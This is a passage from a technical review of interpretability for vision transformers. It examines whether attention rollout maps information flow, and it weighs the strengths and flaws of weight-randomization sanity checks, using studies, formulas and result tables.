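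These results show that an attention map can be informative without naming a class. They are not evidence for rollout in particular, because the DINO maps come from the last layer alone. A method can also explain a specific output without using classes. *HiLRP* (2026) computes the similarity between an encoder's vectors for an image and its mirror image, then traces that number back to the pixels.

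### The industrial inspection study

The most detailed recent evidence in rollout's favour comes from Jia and colleagues, who proposed the "native-readout hypothesis" in May 2026. It holds that an explanation's distance from the operations the model uses to reach its decision limits how faithful the explanation can be. Rollout reads attention matrices that the network itself uses, while Grad-CAM reconstructs importance from gradients. Jia and colleagues therefore expected rollout on a ViT to do better on deletion and insertion tests than Grad-CAM on other networks. They also expected the gap to shrink when one black-box method was applied to every network.

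Their main dataset, WM-811K, has 172,950 labelled maps of silicon wafers in nine classes, including "no defect". They trained four kinds of network from scratch, with three random seeds each. ViT-Tiny is a standard ViT with a class token. Swin-Tiny is a transformer that keeps a spatial grid of features and has no class token. The other two are convolutional networks, DenseNet121 and a ResNet18 with added attention modules. The deletion and insertion tests used 594 wafer images per kind of network and always measured the predicted class.

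A smaller experiment used MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of manufactured objects. Pretrained versions of the four networks learned to separate good objects from defective ones, and the tests covered 200 defective objects with one seed. The black-box control was RISE (Petsiuk et al.), which hides random parts of an image thousands of times and scores each region by the class probabilities the network outputs when that region is visible.

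| Network and method | Wafers: deletion | Wafers: insertion | Wafers: deletion with RISE | MVTec AD: deletion | MVTec AD: deletion with RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.211 | 0.693 | 0.093 | 0.770 | 0.656 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.480 | 0.096 | 0.509 | 0.709 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.091 | 0.413 | 0.886 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.511 | 0.130 | 0.671 | 0.938 |

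Rollout did best on both wafer tests, with the lowest deletion area and the highest insertion area. On the same ViT, a random order of pixels gave a deletion area of 0.480 and last-layer attention gave 0.367, so multiplying across layers helped here. The result is not explained by ViT-Tiny being the least accurate of the four classifiers, because on the 140 images that every network classified correctly, rollout scored 0.216 and the others scored between 0.452 and 0.554.

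Other controls support the hypothesis less. On both convolutional networks, Grad-CAM did about as well as a random order, so rollout was being compared with maps that contained almost no useful information. RISE, which does not use the model's internals, had a lower deletion area than rollout on the same ViT. The blurred fill reversed the order of the model families, with a deletion area of 0.693 for rollout and 0.559 for ResNet18.

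Jia and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to the ViT itself and got 0.492, no better than random. They take this as evidence that the explanation method, not the architecture, made the difference. But the control is probably unfair to Grad-CAM. They took its features from the last transformer layer, and their example map is blank. In a standard ViT the head takes only the class token as input, so the last layer's output patch vectors have no effect on any logit and their gradients are zero. If the features came from that point, Grad-CAM had only zero gradients to weight them with.

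On MVTec AD, rollout had the worst deletion area of the four, although its map overlapped most with the true defects. Jia and colleagues suggest pretraining, the different task and the ViT's lower accuracy as possible reasons, but their data cannot separate these. They conclude that a method's closeness to the model's computation helps predict which networks it suits but does not guarantee the best explanation.

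Even rollout's good result on wafers does not show whether it maps information flow or class evidence. Each wafer has one label, and the tests measure only the predicted class. If a single defect dominates the wafer, the pixels that feed into the class token are probably also the ones that support that class.

### Whether rollout is right about flow

A map of information flow can leave out the class, but it must measure how much each patch supplied. That amount depends on both the attention weights and the value vectors, and rollout omits the value vectors. In the dog and cat example, the attention weights were 0.2 for the dog patch and 0.4 for the cat patch, which suggests that the cat patch supplied twice as much. After weighting, the value vectors had lengths of 0.72 and 0.89, so the cat patch supplied only about a quarter more.

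Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Token Transformation Matters*, tried to correct this for ViTs. They multiply each attention weight by how much the layer lengthens a token's vector and by how well it preserves the vector's direction. They also correct for the MLPs. Their maps did better than those from earlier methods on perturbation and segmentation tests. But the method also weights attention by class gradients, so these results don't isolate the contribution of information flow.

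The fixed half share for the residual connection is also doubtful. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared the size of the vector that the residual connection carries with the size of what each attention or MLP step adds. In the first half of a ViT-B/16, the class token's vector passed mostly through the residual connection, while the patches received large additions. In the second half this was reversed. An equal split therefore probably gives early attention too much influence on the class token's row. That would fit the patch-sending experiment, where leaving out early layers gave better results.

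Rollout gives the residual connection a weight of one half in each layer, so over twelve layers a token's direct residual path gets a weight of 0.5¹², or 1 in 4,096. Yet Raghu and colleagues found that patch tokens in the final layer still resemble the image content at their own position more than content elsewhere.

The opposite error is also possible. According to *DINO-QPM* (2026), Darcet and colleagues concluded that ViTs store information about the whole image in a few patch tokens from uninformative areas. Rollout can trace some of that information back through the attention weights, but the fixed half share still credits the uninformative patch at every layer.

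Averaging the heads is another assumption, and avoiding it is not simple. *There is More to Attention* multiplies each head's matrices across layers separately, then filters and combines the results. On photographs of Mexican buildings, this gave a deletion area of 0.323, against 0.345 for rollout. But head 1 in one layer has no special link to head 1 in the next, because every layer mixes the heads' outputs. Abnar and Zuidema had warned that treating heads separately could amount to assuming no such mixing.

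Finally, the contraction that Biccari and colleagues describe can erase the difference between the class token's row and the others. In their 11-layer age-prediction models, any two rows of the averaged rollout matrix differed by a total of at most about 0.0015, out of a possible 2.

### Evidence that would confirm a map of flow

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) measures flow more directly, in text models. It sets one token's value vector to zero within a layer, leaves the attention weights unchanged, and records how far another token's output vector moves. The result includes the effects of the residual connection, the normalization and the MLP. In the language model BERT, multiplying these scores across layers gave a rank correlation of 0.26 with the effect of blanking out words, or 0.31 after fine-tuning. Multiplying raw attention in the same way gave −0.10 and −0.07.

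This is a poor result for rollout on a grammar task much like the one where Abnar and Zuidema's small model gave 0.71. It also suggests that the problem is mainly the attention weights, not the multiplication. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) supports this. On two common faithfulness measures, rollout over measured contributions between tokens beat every other method the paper tested.

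For a ViT, the corresponding test would block one patch at a time and measure the change in the class token's final vector instead of a logit:

$$d_j = 1 - \cos\left(z,\, z^{(-j)}\right)$$

Here *z*⁽⁻ʲ⁾ is the final vector with patch *j* blocked. No class appears in this formula, so it tests the claim that defenders of rollout make. Rollout's ranking of the patches should agree with the ranking by *d*, and more closely than last-layer attention's ranking does.

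Blocking a patch can also disturb the model in other ways, so two further checks would help. One is to use images in which a single known patch contains the information the task requires, as the subject does in the verb sentences. The other is to train a simple classifier to predict a property of one patch, such as its colour, from the class token's final vector. The classifier should succeed more often for patches with high rollout scores.

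## The case that weight randomization is a poor judge of explanations

A map of information flow doesn't have to change with the class, but it should change with the weights, because the weights determine what information flows where. Both sides of the argument over rollout can therefore accept the idea behind the randomization test. The test's critics accept it too, but they object to scoring a method as better the more its maps change. Nearly all of the critics' experiments used convolutional networks, and only some of their arguments apply to ViTs.

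### Two tests with opposite results

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared the randomization test with a test of faithfulness, using three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0) and 1,000 ImageNet images. They used cascading randomization for the first test. For the second, a form of deletion, they replaced the 30 regions that a map scored highest, one by one, with patches from a blurred copy of the image.

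Guided Backprop did worse in the randomization test than the plain gradient, gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. But in the faithfulness test, Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did substantially better than all three. Binder and colleagues report this gap as curves and don't give a single figure for its size.

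Newer results for VGG-16 are similar. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) reports selectivity, a deletion-style score for which lower is better, of 3.28 for Guided Backprop and 4.84 for Integrated Gradients. The comparison is not quite fair, because Zimmermann and Loho had optimized the layer from which they took the Guided Backprop map. Random maps also scored better than Integrated Gradients, at 3.57, so the measure may be unreliable.

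When two tests disagree, either could be wrong. Binder and colleagues concede that blurring patches produces implausible images and that a different fill would give different results. They still trust the faithfulness test more because it examines the trained network that people use. They find it unclear what practical property is measured by the randomization test, which examines a network that nobody would deploy.

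### What survives when the top layers are random

Cascading randomization starts at the head, so the lower layers stay trained for much of the test. Binder and colleagues write the partly randomized network as *g*(*φ*(*x*)), where *φ* is the trained lower part and *g* the random upper part. If *φ* does not respond to a pixel, *g* cannot respond to it, whatever its weights. A faithful map must give that pixel a low score both before and after randomization, which keeps the two maps similar.

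They showed this on VGG-16 by keeping everything up to layer 12, randomizing the rest with five different seeds, and making LRP maps of three photographs. Both before and after randomization, the maps highlighted the outline of a fish and a golf ball with its flagstick, and left the surface of a lake and the grass blank.

The argument about *φ* explains only why blank regions stay blank. To explain why prominent regions stay prominent, Binder and colleagues consider a single neuron in the first random layer. Suppose that it receives a group of strong activations from one region and a group of weak ones from another, and that every strong activation is at least *K* times as large as every weak one. Its random weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's contribution equals or exceeds it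 is at most

$$P = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{K}{\sqrt{n_{\text{weak}}/n_{\text{strong}}}}\right)$$

where *n* is the number of activations in each group. With ten activations of 5 and ten of 1, *K* is 5 and the probability is about 6 percent. With forty weak activations instead of ten, it is 12 percent. The region that was active before randomization therefore usually still dominates the neuron's input, although the output has become meaningless. Binder and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the activations of their three ImageNet networks and found them to be low there too.

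A map can therefore stay similar after randomization because it explains the randomized network correctly too. But the theorem covers only one neuron, and extending it to a map assumes a network built from ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. Binder and colleagues give examples for whole networks, such as the fish, but no proof.

Skip connections are another reason maps stay similar after randomization. In a ResNet, each block adds its output to a copy of its input, and randomizing the weights inside the block leaves that copy unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet-34 and found that the 1,000 logits before and after were clearly correlated. The LRP map for the true class also stayed largely the same. When they split the map into two parts, only the part that had passed through the random weights changed. A map that changed completely would have been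 wrong, because the network was still computing much the same thing.

ViTs have such connections too, so this argument probably applies to them when only one layer is randomized. It is weaker for the cascading test, where the random head makes the predictions useless from the first step.

Binder and colleagues suggest leaving out pixels to which *φ* does not respond and removing the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. Both changes would need a different design for each architecture, so the test would lose its generality. Binder and colleagues also suggest randomizing from the bottom up, which destroys the strong activations first.

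### How noise lowers similarity

The other main objection concerns the measurement. For a window of map *A* and the same window of map *B*, SSIM is

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{C_1 + 2\,\bar{a}\,\bar{b}}{C_1 + \bar{a}^2 + \bar{b}^2} \times \frac{C_2 + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(a,b)}{C_2 + \mathrm{var}(a) + \mathrm{var}(b)}$$

*a* and *b* are the two maps' values in the window, a bar marks the mean, var is the variance, cov is the covariance, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are small constants. Binder and colleagues prove that, for fixed means and a covariance of zero or more, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. Independent random noise has zero covariance, so it gets the best possible result in a test where low similarity counts as good.

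Noise can lower the SSIM between a real method's maps. Suppose the two windows have equal means, so that the first fraction is 1, and each has a variance of 0.04, with a covariance of 0.02 and *C*₂ = 0.0009. The SSIM is 0.0409 / 0.0809, or about 0.51. Adding independent noise with a variance of 0.04 to each map doubles each variance but leaves the covariance at 0.02, so the SSIM falls to 0.0409 / 0.1609, or about 0.25. The method appears twice as sensitive to the weights, although only the noise has changed. For two maps of pure noise with the original variance, the SSIM would be about 0.01.

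Gradients in deep ReLU networks look statistically like noise. Binder and colleagues therefore argue that gradient methods do well on the test both because they respond to the weights and because they are noisy, and that the test cannot separate these effects. They prove similar results for Spearman correlation and for the mean squared difference between normalized maps, so changing the measure does not help much. The mean squared difference is 2 for uncorrelated maps that average zero, and the gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to that value in their experiments.

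Conversely, smooth maps can score as similar after randomization even when their highest-ranked patches have changed. In a ViT study, *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after full randomization, although the overlap in the top tenth of patches had fallen to 0.109, about the level of chance. Rollout maps are also non-negative and often smooth, so a high cosine similarity would be weak evidence that they ignore the weights.

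### Two revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test, which they call the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT). Weber and Lapuschkin also worked on Binder and colleagues' paper, so the two papers are not independent.

Smooth MPRT averages out the noise before comparing maps. It adds small random disturbances *η* to the image, makes a map *Φ* for each disturbed copy, and averages the maps. It does this for the trained network *f* and the randomized network *f̂* and then computes the similarity *ρ* of the two averages:

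$$q_{\text{smooth}} = \rho\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Phi(x+\eta_i, f),\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Phi(x+\eta_i, \hat f)\right)$$

Hedström and colleagues tried averaging up to 300 copies and recommend 50, because the results changed little beyond that. On ImageNet, averaging greatly raised the SSIM of gradient methods and barely affected Guided Backprop, as expected from the noise argument. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore seems to explain only a small part of the differences between methods. Averaging also removes noise that a user of the method would see.

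Efficient MPRT does not compare the two maps point by point. It measures how complex each map is and reports the relative rise after randomizing the whole network:

$$q_{\text{efficient}} = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_b \ln p_b$$

Here *e* is the map from the trained network and *ê* the map from the random one. The complexity *ξ* is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values with *B* bins (100 in the experiments), where *p*<sub>b</sub> is the share of values in bin *b*. The reasoning is that a random network's output carries less information, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered. A positive result counts as good.

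Suppose a map has 16 patches, with their values sorted into four bins. If the trained network's map has 12 patches in the lowest bin and 4 in the highest, its entropy is −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25) = 0.562. If the random network's map has 4 patches in each bin, its entropy is ln 4 = 1.386. The relative increase in entropy is then (1.386 − 0.562) / 0.562, or about 1.47.

A histogram does not record where the values are. If randomization moved the four bright patches from the dog to the cat, the entropy would stay at 0.562 and the result would be 0, the same as for a map that had not changed. Efficient MPRT therefore avoids the problems of similarity measures but no longer tests directly whether the map changes.

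Hedström and colleagues applied it to ten explanation methods and a control that produced random maps. No method was best across all the networks and datasets, and the rankings differed considerably from those of the original test. Guided Backprop, which had failed the original test, ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Random maps ranked lower than under the original test, but Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and one version of LRP sometimes did slightly worse than random.

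They also tested the tests. A reliable test should give stable results after a small disturbance to the image or the network and different results after a disruptive one. They combined both properties in a score from 0 to 1, for four groups of methods on each combination of data and network. Averaging the four groups gives these values:

| Data and network | Original test | Smooth MPRT | Efficient MPRT |
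|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, LeNet | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Clothing pictures, LeNet | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The original test was not the best of the three in any of the 16 comparisons. But Efficient MPRT has a clear advantage only on the small greyscale images of digits, and all three tests are about equally reliable on ImageNet.

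The order of randomization made a more visible difference to the maps. Starting at the bottom changed all methods' maps more than starting at the top, including those of Guided Backprop, which had seemed almost unaffected by top-down randomization. Yet accuracy on ImageNet fell to about 0.001, which is chance for 1,000 classes, as soon as Hedström and colleagues randomized one layer at either end.

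A later study of satellite and aerial images supports both the case for Efficient MPRT and the doubts about it. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, compared ten measures of explanation quality on ResNets. Efficient MPRT had a reliability of 0.68, tied for second behind a robustness measure, which had 0.79. Despite this reliability, it rated random maps above at least one real explanation method on all three datasets. On one dataset, random maps scored 0.36, while the occlusion method scored 0.34 and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses, scored 0.23.

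### The task as a confounder

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the images used in the test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map of a trained network highlights it, and a map of a random network may reasonably do the same. The two maps then look alike because of the picture, whatever method produced them. ImageNet photographs have the same weakness to a lesser degree, since many show one object near the centre.

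They describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the network learns and which images the tester uses, so a test on a single task cannot separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the task. They propose averaging over tasks *t* that could have produced the image *x*:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x;M_t) - S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(t \mid x)$$

*S* is the map, *M*<sub>t</sub> is the network trained on task *t*, and *M′* is a random network. The original test is the special case that uses only natural tasks, such as naming the digit.

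Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network and a random one should rely on different parts of the image. In the simplest task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. The trained network's Guided Backprop maps for intact digits differed clearly from those of a random network.

In another experiment, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digit pictures and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Both reached 99 percent accuracy, and Guided Backprop highlighted the digit for the first and the shape for the second. They also placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to name only the picture that belonged to a chosen group of classes. The fine-tuned network's map covered only the espresso, while maps from a random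 network and from one without fine-tuning covered both pictures.

The plain gradient passed these tests too, so they gave no reason to prefer it to Guided Backprop. The evidence is example maps for two methods, without similarity scores, but it does show that Guided Backprop can respond to what a network has learned. This is consistent with Sixt and colleagues' finding that its maps do not change when only the last layer is random, because training in these tasks also changed the lower layers. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) adopts Yona and Greenfeld's conclusion that a failed check does not prove that a method is generally insensitive to the weights.

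### A condition to meet, not a ranking

Defenders can reply that the test was never meant to rank methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* presents it as a way to rule out methods for certain tasks, and describes the work as a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Adebayo and colleagues also acknowledged that random networks can represent images in useful ways, so a map that ignores the weights may still reveal something about the architecture. Yona and Greenfeld do not dispute that an explanation for debugging must depend on the model, but they doubt that this condition is strong enough to separate existing methods.

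Binder and colleagues, in the conference version of their paper (2023), similarly accept a yes-or-no test of whether randomization has any effect on a map, but they reject using the similarity score to choose between methods. Their criticism applies more to later practice than to the original proposal. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, still lists the test as a metric of fidelity, meaning how well an explanation reflects the model.

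The yes-or-no version has its own drawback. Every method that Hedström and colleagues tested passes, including those that the original paper rejected, because the explanations from all of them changed to some degree. The result also depends on which layers are randomized, as it does for Guided Backprop.

Failing the test does not prove that a map is wrong. Consider a linear classifier and an image in which two pixels are lit, with a value of 1, and the rest are 0. The trained weights for the lit pixels are 0.9 and 0.6, and their random replacements are 0.5 and −0.8. A pixel's contribution is its weight times its value, so a map of these contributions is exactly right for both classifiers, and both maps are zero everywhere except at the two lit pixels. If the tester takes absolute values, as is common for display, the cosine similarity of the maps is 0.91, and the method seems to ignore the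 weights. If the tester keeps the signs, the similarity is −0.03.

A defender of the randomization test can still argue that the unsigned map is of little use for debugging, because an untrained classifier would have produced nearly the same map. That is a good reason not to rely on the map for that image, but it does not make the explanation method wrong.

Passing also does not show that a map is right, because noise that changes with the weights passes too. Suppose a program adds up a network's weights, seeds a random number generator with the total, and outputs the resulting noise as its map. The same network always gets the same map, so repeating the procedure would not reveal the problem. Randomizing any layer changes the seed, so the program would do as well as any method can on SSIM or rank correlation. But Efficient MPRT would give it a result near zero, because the noise is equally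 disordered before and after randomization.

Random maps can also do well on a class specificity check in practice. One measure that Klotz and colleagues used scores how much a method's maps for two classes differ, where higher is better. Random maps scored highest on all three datasets, averaging 0.97.

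## What happens to rollout maps when weights are randomized

Part of attention rollout's response to random weights follows from its formula. The rest requires experiments, and researchers have published very few. Critics of the randomization test worked mainly with convolutional networks, where only an experiment can show how a method responds to random weights.

### Which weights can affect the map

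Rollout uses only attention matrices, so randomizing the classifier head or the last layer's value matrix, output matrix or MLP does not change the map. Randomizing the value matrix, output matrix or MLP of an earlier layer can change it, because these parts alter the tokens from which later layers compute their attention.

The table applies this to ViT-Base with a head for 1,000 classes. Randomizing any of these groups can change the logits.

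| Weights | Millions of weights | Can the rollout map change? |
|---|---|---|
| Head and final normalization | 0.77 | No |
| Last layer: values, output matrix, second normalization, MLP | 5.91 | No |
| Last layer: queries, keys, first normalization | 1.18 | Yes |
| The eleven earlier layers | 77.97 | Yes |
| Patch and position embeddings, class token | 0.74 | Yes |

About 6.7 million of the 86.6 million weights, or 8 percent, have no effect on the map.

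Training the head doesn't change the map either. If someone freezes everything below the head and trains a new head on shuffled labels, the new classifier learns nothing about how images relate to their correct labels. Its rollout maps are still identical to those of a classifier with a properly trained head. Adebayo and colleagues avoided this situation in their label test by retraining whole networks.

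Training the head separately is common in practice. *An interpretable vision transformer framework for automated brain tumor classification* (2026) describes a ViT trained in two stages to classify MRI scans, with rollout heatmaps laid over the scans. In the first stage, which the paper describes as rapid adaptation of the head, training accuracy rose from 79 to 91 percent. If the rest of the network was frozen during that stage, as this description suggests, the classifier's training error more than halved while its rollout maps stayed the same.

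### A network with uniform attention

Now suppose that attention is uniform, so that each of *n* tokens gives a weight of 1/*n* to every token. Let *U* be the matrix with 1/*n* in every position. Averaging a second time changes nothing, so *UU* = *U*, and two layers of rollout give

$$\left(\tfrac12 I + \tfrac12 U\right)^2 = \tfrac14 I + \tfrac14 U + \tfrac14 U + \tfrac14 U = \tfrac14 I + \tfrac34 U$$

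Each further layer halves the identity's share, so for *L* layers

$$R = 2^{-L} I + \left(1 - 2^{-L}\right) U$$

In the class token's row, the identity matrix adds only to the class token's own entry, which the map leaves out. Every patch gets the same score whatever the image shows, (1 − 2⁻ᴸ)/*n*, or about 0.0051 in ViT-Base. In the earlier example with a class token, a dog patch and a cat patch, two layers of uniform attention give the row (0.50, 0.25, 0.25).

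Cascading randomization reaches this state only at the end. Suppose that the top *k* layers have random weights and uniform attention, while the lower layers keep their trained weights. Nothing in the upper layers affects the attention below them, so the product *P* of the lower layers' matrices is the same as before, and

$$R = \left[\,2^{-k} I + \left(1 - 2^{-k}\right) U\,\right] P$$

The class token's row is now a blend of its own row in *P* and the average of all the rows of *P*. Making only layer 2 of the example uniform changes the row from (0.435, 0.285, 0.280) to (0.417, 0.333, 0.250). The difference between the dog and cat patches grows from 0.005 to 0.083. The rescaled heatmap still shows a bright dog patch beside a dark cat patch, although the head and the last layer are both random.

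The contraction that Biccari and colleagues measured would make a rollout map more likely to survive randomization of the upper layers in a deep network. Once the rows of *P* are nearly equal, how the upper layers mix them has little effect, so the map can change much only when the cascade reaches the lower layers. A rollout map that persists through the first half of a cascade may therefore accurately reflect the half that is still trained.

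### When random weights give uniform attention

Whether a random network has uniform attention depends on the size of its weights. Suppose that each normalized token in ViT-Base has 768 components with an average square of 1, and that the query and key weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. Each component of a query or key then has a variance of 768*σ*². Dividing the dot product by the square root of *d* cancels the effect of the head's size, so the attention scores have a standard deviation of

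$$s = 768\,\sigma^2$$

With *σ* = 0.02, a common choice for initializing transformers, *s* is about 0.31. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so a token whose score is one standard deviation above average gets e^0.31, or 1.36 times the weight of a token with an average score. Averaging over twelve heads evens out much of the remaining variation, so the attention is close to uniform and the rollout map is close to flat.

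This result does not hold for larger random weights. Xavier initialization, another standard scheme, sets *σ* to about 0.036 for these matrices, which raises *s* to 1 and the factor to 2.7. Some testers shuffle the trained values within each matrix instead of drawing new ones, which leaves *σ* at its trained value. If training had raised *σ* to 0.05, *s* would be 1.92 and the factor 6.8. Attention in the shuffled network would then concentrate on a few more or less arbitrary tokens, and the map would be far from flat.

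Small variations in a nearly flat map can still reflect the image's content. Patches that look alike have similar vectors, and therefore similar keys under any weights, so they tend to receive similar attention. A random network may therefore give slightly different scores to a plain background and an object in front of it. Rescaling the map to span 0 to 1 shows this difference at full contrast. The result could look like an outline of the object, similar to the edges that appear in the gradients of a random convolutional network.

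### How the similarity measure affects the result

A comparison between a trained network's map and a flat one can come out as nearly identical or as unrelated, depending on the measure. Take a map with no negative scores, and let *v* be its standard deviation divided by its mean. For *N* patches with mean *μ*, the cosine similarity with a flat map is

$$\cos = \frac{N\mu}{\sqrt{N}\,\sqrt{N\mu^2\,(1+v^2)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+v^2}}$$

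With *v* = 0.3, the cosine similarity is 0.96. Randomization has removed all the differences between patches, but someone who used this measure would conclude that it had barely affected the map.

For two maps with spreads *v*₁ and *v*₂ and a Pearson correlation of *r*, the general formula is

$$\cos = \frac{1 + r\,v_1 v_2}{\sqrt{(1+v_1^2)(1+v_2^2)}}$$

The correlation has little influence when the spreads are small. The table compares a map with a flat map and with its own reverse, in which the highest scores become the lowest (*r* = −1).

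| Spread *v* | Cosine with a flat map | Cosine with the reversed map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.980 |
| 0.3 | 0.958 | 0.835 |
| 0.6 | 0.857 | 0.471 |
| 1.0 | 0.707 | 0.000 |

Rank correlation and top-patch overlap don't depend on the maps' shared average level. If the random map is nearly flat and its small differences between patches are accidental, the rank correlation will be around 0, and about 10% of the patches in one map's top tenth will also be in the other's, as expected by chance. If the map is exactly flat, rank correlation is undefined because all patches tie.

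Rescaling also affects cosine similarity. For a map with a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 0.3 and a minimum of 0.4, subtracting the minimum lowers the mean to 0.6 and raises *v* to 0.5, so the cosine with a flat map falls from 0.96 to 0.89. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues rescaled their maps to the range from −1 to 1 before comparing them, and noted that this can ignore special properties of some methods. Such rescaling does not affect rank correlation.

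### Direct tests of rollout

Only two studies appear to have applied a randomization test to plain rollout in a vision transformer, although others may exist. *Explainability and Evaluation of Vision Transformers* (Stassin, Corduant and colleagues, 2023) tested 13 methods on a ViT-B/16 with 2,000 ImageNet photographs: three based on gradients, three from the Grad-CAM family, RISE, and six designed for transformers, including rollout and two methods by Chefer and colleagues. For each photograph, the study correlated the trained network's map with the map from an untrained network of the same design, and counted a low correlation as good.

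Stassin and colleagues published the average scores as a bar chart, but they don't give or discuss rollout's score in the text. They report that randomly generated maps came first, as expected when low similarity is the goal, and that Integrated Gradients ranked near the bottom. The ranking differed from the one they got by changing the target class, which they find unsurprising because the two tests examine different things.

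The other study, *qZACH-ViT* (July 2026), reports numerical results. It presents a very small medical image classifier with two transformer layers, about 250,000 weights, and no class token. The network produces its own explanation by computing evidence for each class at every patch, and the average over patches gives that class's logit. The test covered 28 images, four from each of seven medical datasets, and compared each map before and after randomizing the whole network.

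| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% of patches | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 | 0.0102 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 | 0.0890 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 | 0.0373 |
| Rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 | 0.0210 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 | 0.0000 |
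| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 | 0.0002 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. Lower values in the first three columns and higher values in the last therefore indicate a larger change.

Rollout maps changed more than those of any method except Integrated Gradients when measured by cosine similarity, but changed the least when measured by rank correlation and top-patch overlap. An overlap of 0.259 means that about five of the twenty highest-scoring patches stayed in the top twenty, compared with two expected by chance. So most of the trained network's ranking disappeared, but some of it probably survived, perhaps because similar-looking patches get similar attention under any weights.

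*qZACH-ViT* describes Integrated Gradients as the most clearly weight-sensitive method on all four measures. This contradicts its table, where Integrated Gradients had the second-highest overlap, behind rollout.

Cosine similarity is especially misleading for gradient-weighted rollout. A cosine that rounds to 1.000 together with a negative rank correlation almost certainly means both maps were nearly flat, with a standard deviation of at most about 3 percent of the mean. The identity matrix is the likely cause. The network has no class token, so the test averaged the rollout matrix over all its rows, which makes the identity add the same amount to every patch. If the gradient-weighted attention is small by comparison, this constant makes up almost the whole map.

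The same constant affects plain rollout. With two layers, the identity alone contributes a quarter of each averaged map, adding the same amount to every patch whether or not the network is trained. Cosine similarity might be lower in a standard ViT, where the identity contributes directly only to the class token's own entry, which the map drops. The small number of images, the shallow network and the missing error margins are further reasons not to apply the figures to ViT-Base.

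### Tests of other maps for vision transformers

Several newer methods come with their own randomization tests. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomizes the linear layers in the attention modules of DeiT-small, a twelve-layer ViT, starting at the top and extending downwards several layers at a time. The MLPs keep their trained weights. The paper shows the resulting maps and concludes that randomization destroys them, but it gives no similarity scores for this test.

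*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces HiT, a redesigned transformer that provides its own saliency maps. The paper randomizes HiT's layers from deepest to shallowest and reports the absolute rank and Pearson correlations between the resulting maps and the original. Randomizing the classification layer reduced rank correlation more steeply than Pearson correlation, so the choice of measure mattered here too. HiT's maps respond to that layer, whereas rollout maps cannot.

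The largest recent study is Cedro and Chlebus (2026), *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*. They fine-tuned two pretrained ViTs to classify pet photographs, randomized the weights of ten randomly selected layers, and compared the maps before and after. Their degradation score is one minus the absolute correlation, so 0 means no change in pattern and 1 means no correlation. They used 32 images for each of three random seeds.

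| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency (plain gradient) | 0.832 | 0.785 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.930 | 0.922 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.693 | 0.571 |
| Feature Permutation | 0.929 | 0.880 |

GradientSHAP averages gradients over noisy images between a baseline and the original. Feature Permutation swaps a patch among the images in a batch and measures how much performance changes. The study shows that most of the pattern in all five kinds of map depends on a ViT's weights. None of the five methods combines attention matrices, so the study does not show how rollout would perform.

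The differences between the two networks are harder to interpret. ViT-L/16 has 24 transformer layers and ViT-B/16 has 12, so randomizing ten layers disrupts a smaller share of the larger network. That alone could explain why four of the five scores are lower for ViT-L/16.

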